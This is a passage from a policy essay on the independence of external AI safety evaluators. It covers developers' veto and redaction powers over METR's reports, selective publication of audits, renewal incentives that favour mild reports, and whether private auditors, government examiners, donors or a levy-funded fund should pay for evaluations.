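| Non-renewal | The client replaces an evaluator after a bad report and gives no reason | Fixed terms, or a new random assignment each time |
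| Loss of licence | The government withdraws or fails to renew a critic's licence | Listed grounds, a hearing and an appeal |

The clearest failure is letting a developer approve the evaluator's text. OpenAI had this power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic keeps it over evaluators in its first tier.

Under the terms of Anthropic's new third tier, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and redactions must be narrowly defined. The older terms behind the November assessment allowed redaction of any non-public information, which includes most of what an evaluator learns inside a company. METR could in practice publish its broad conclusions, but conclusions are easier to dismiss without their evidence, and a company could remove more of the evidence for findings it disliked. An inspector could detect this by comparing how much the company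 had cut from reassuring and alarming passages.

A developer that chooses its auditors can distort the record even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. A developer that must publish its first evaluation has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can privately commission three independent evaluations and publish only the most favorable, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A public register that lists each evaluation on the day its contract begins would show that two reports were missing. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for a similar reason.

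Evaluators have a financial reason to write mild reports when clients can decline to renew their contracts. If a client renews a $1 million annual contract with 90% probability after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one, the harsh report costs the evaluator $300,000 in expected income. If ten evaluators instead draw lots for the work each year, each has a 10% chance of getting it after either kind of report, so a harsh report costs nothing. But a lottery doesn't reward careful work either, so somebody must be able to exclude careless evaluators, based only on their methods and conduct.

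### Who should pay

Most people in this debate accept that developers should not be able to buy the findings they want, but disagree about whether private auditors, government examiners or donors can best prevent it.

Brundage and colleagues want for-profit and non-profit firms to audit AI companies, mainly so that the public does not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise and agility. CAISI's funding of about $15 million and its succession of leaders lend some support to this argument. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external evaluators, though each company can choose its own. Evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat's factories suggests that evaluators picked and paid by their clients will be too lenient, and professional standards did not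 prevent this in either case. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of them also work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so their preference for private auditors deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

Supporters of government examiners point out that an official can demand documents that a private evaluator has to request. Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing power because METR had access only with Anthropic's permission. It would have found this much harder with a government examiner who had powers like a bank examiner's. An examiner also has no contract to lose. However, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, while no client has stopped METR from publishing altogether. Government examination therefore protects findings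 from the developer better than it protects them from the government. It may suit countries that can also give examiners a duty to publish and some protection from dismissal.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on money from the companies it evaluates or from the government. In 2026, METR twice said publicly that Anthropic's risk reports were deficient, and it had no fee to lose by saying so. This is encouraging, but it is only one evaluator, dealing with a company that chose to invite it back. There are no reports to compare from evaluators that developers never invite. Donors can have preferences too, and those who give because they fear AI may welcome alarming results. They can also lose interest, which matters more for an evaluator with a legal role than for a research group.

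Kalkar and colleagues look for a way to put an intermediary between evaluators and those who pay them, without using taxpayers' money. The PCAOB is a partial model because American law funds it through compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. An AI fund could similarly charge each large developer by a fixed formula, such as a share of its spending on computing, and pay evaluators chosen at random. A developer would owe the same amount whether its report was harsh or mild. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence for this option than exists for the others, although the pollution auditors did not need access to anyone's secrets to take their measurements.

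The funding need not be large. METR's project took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each had a similar assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act would require of large companies, the work would take about 275 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time people for this one question. A fund could easily pay six people, or even sixty, but it would be harder to find that many who can understand a frontier company's internal data, have not recently worked for such a company, and do not hope to work for one.
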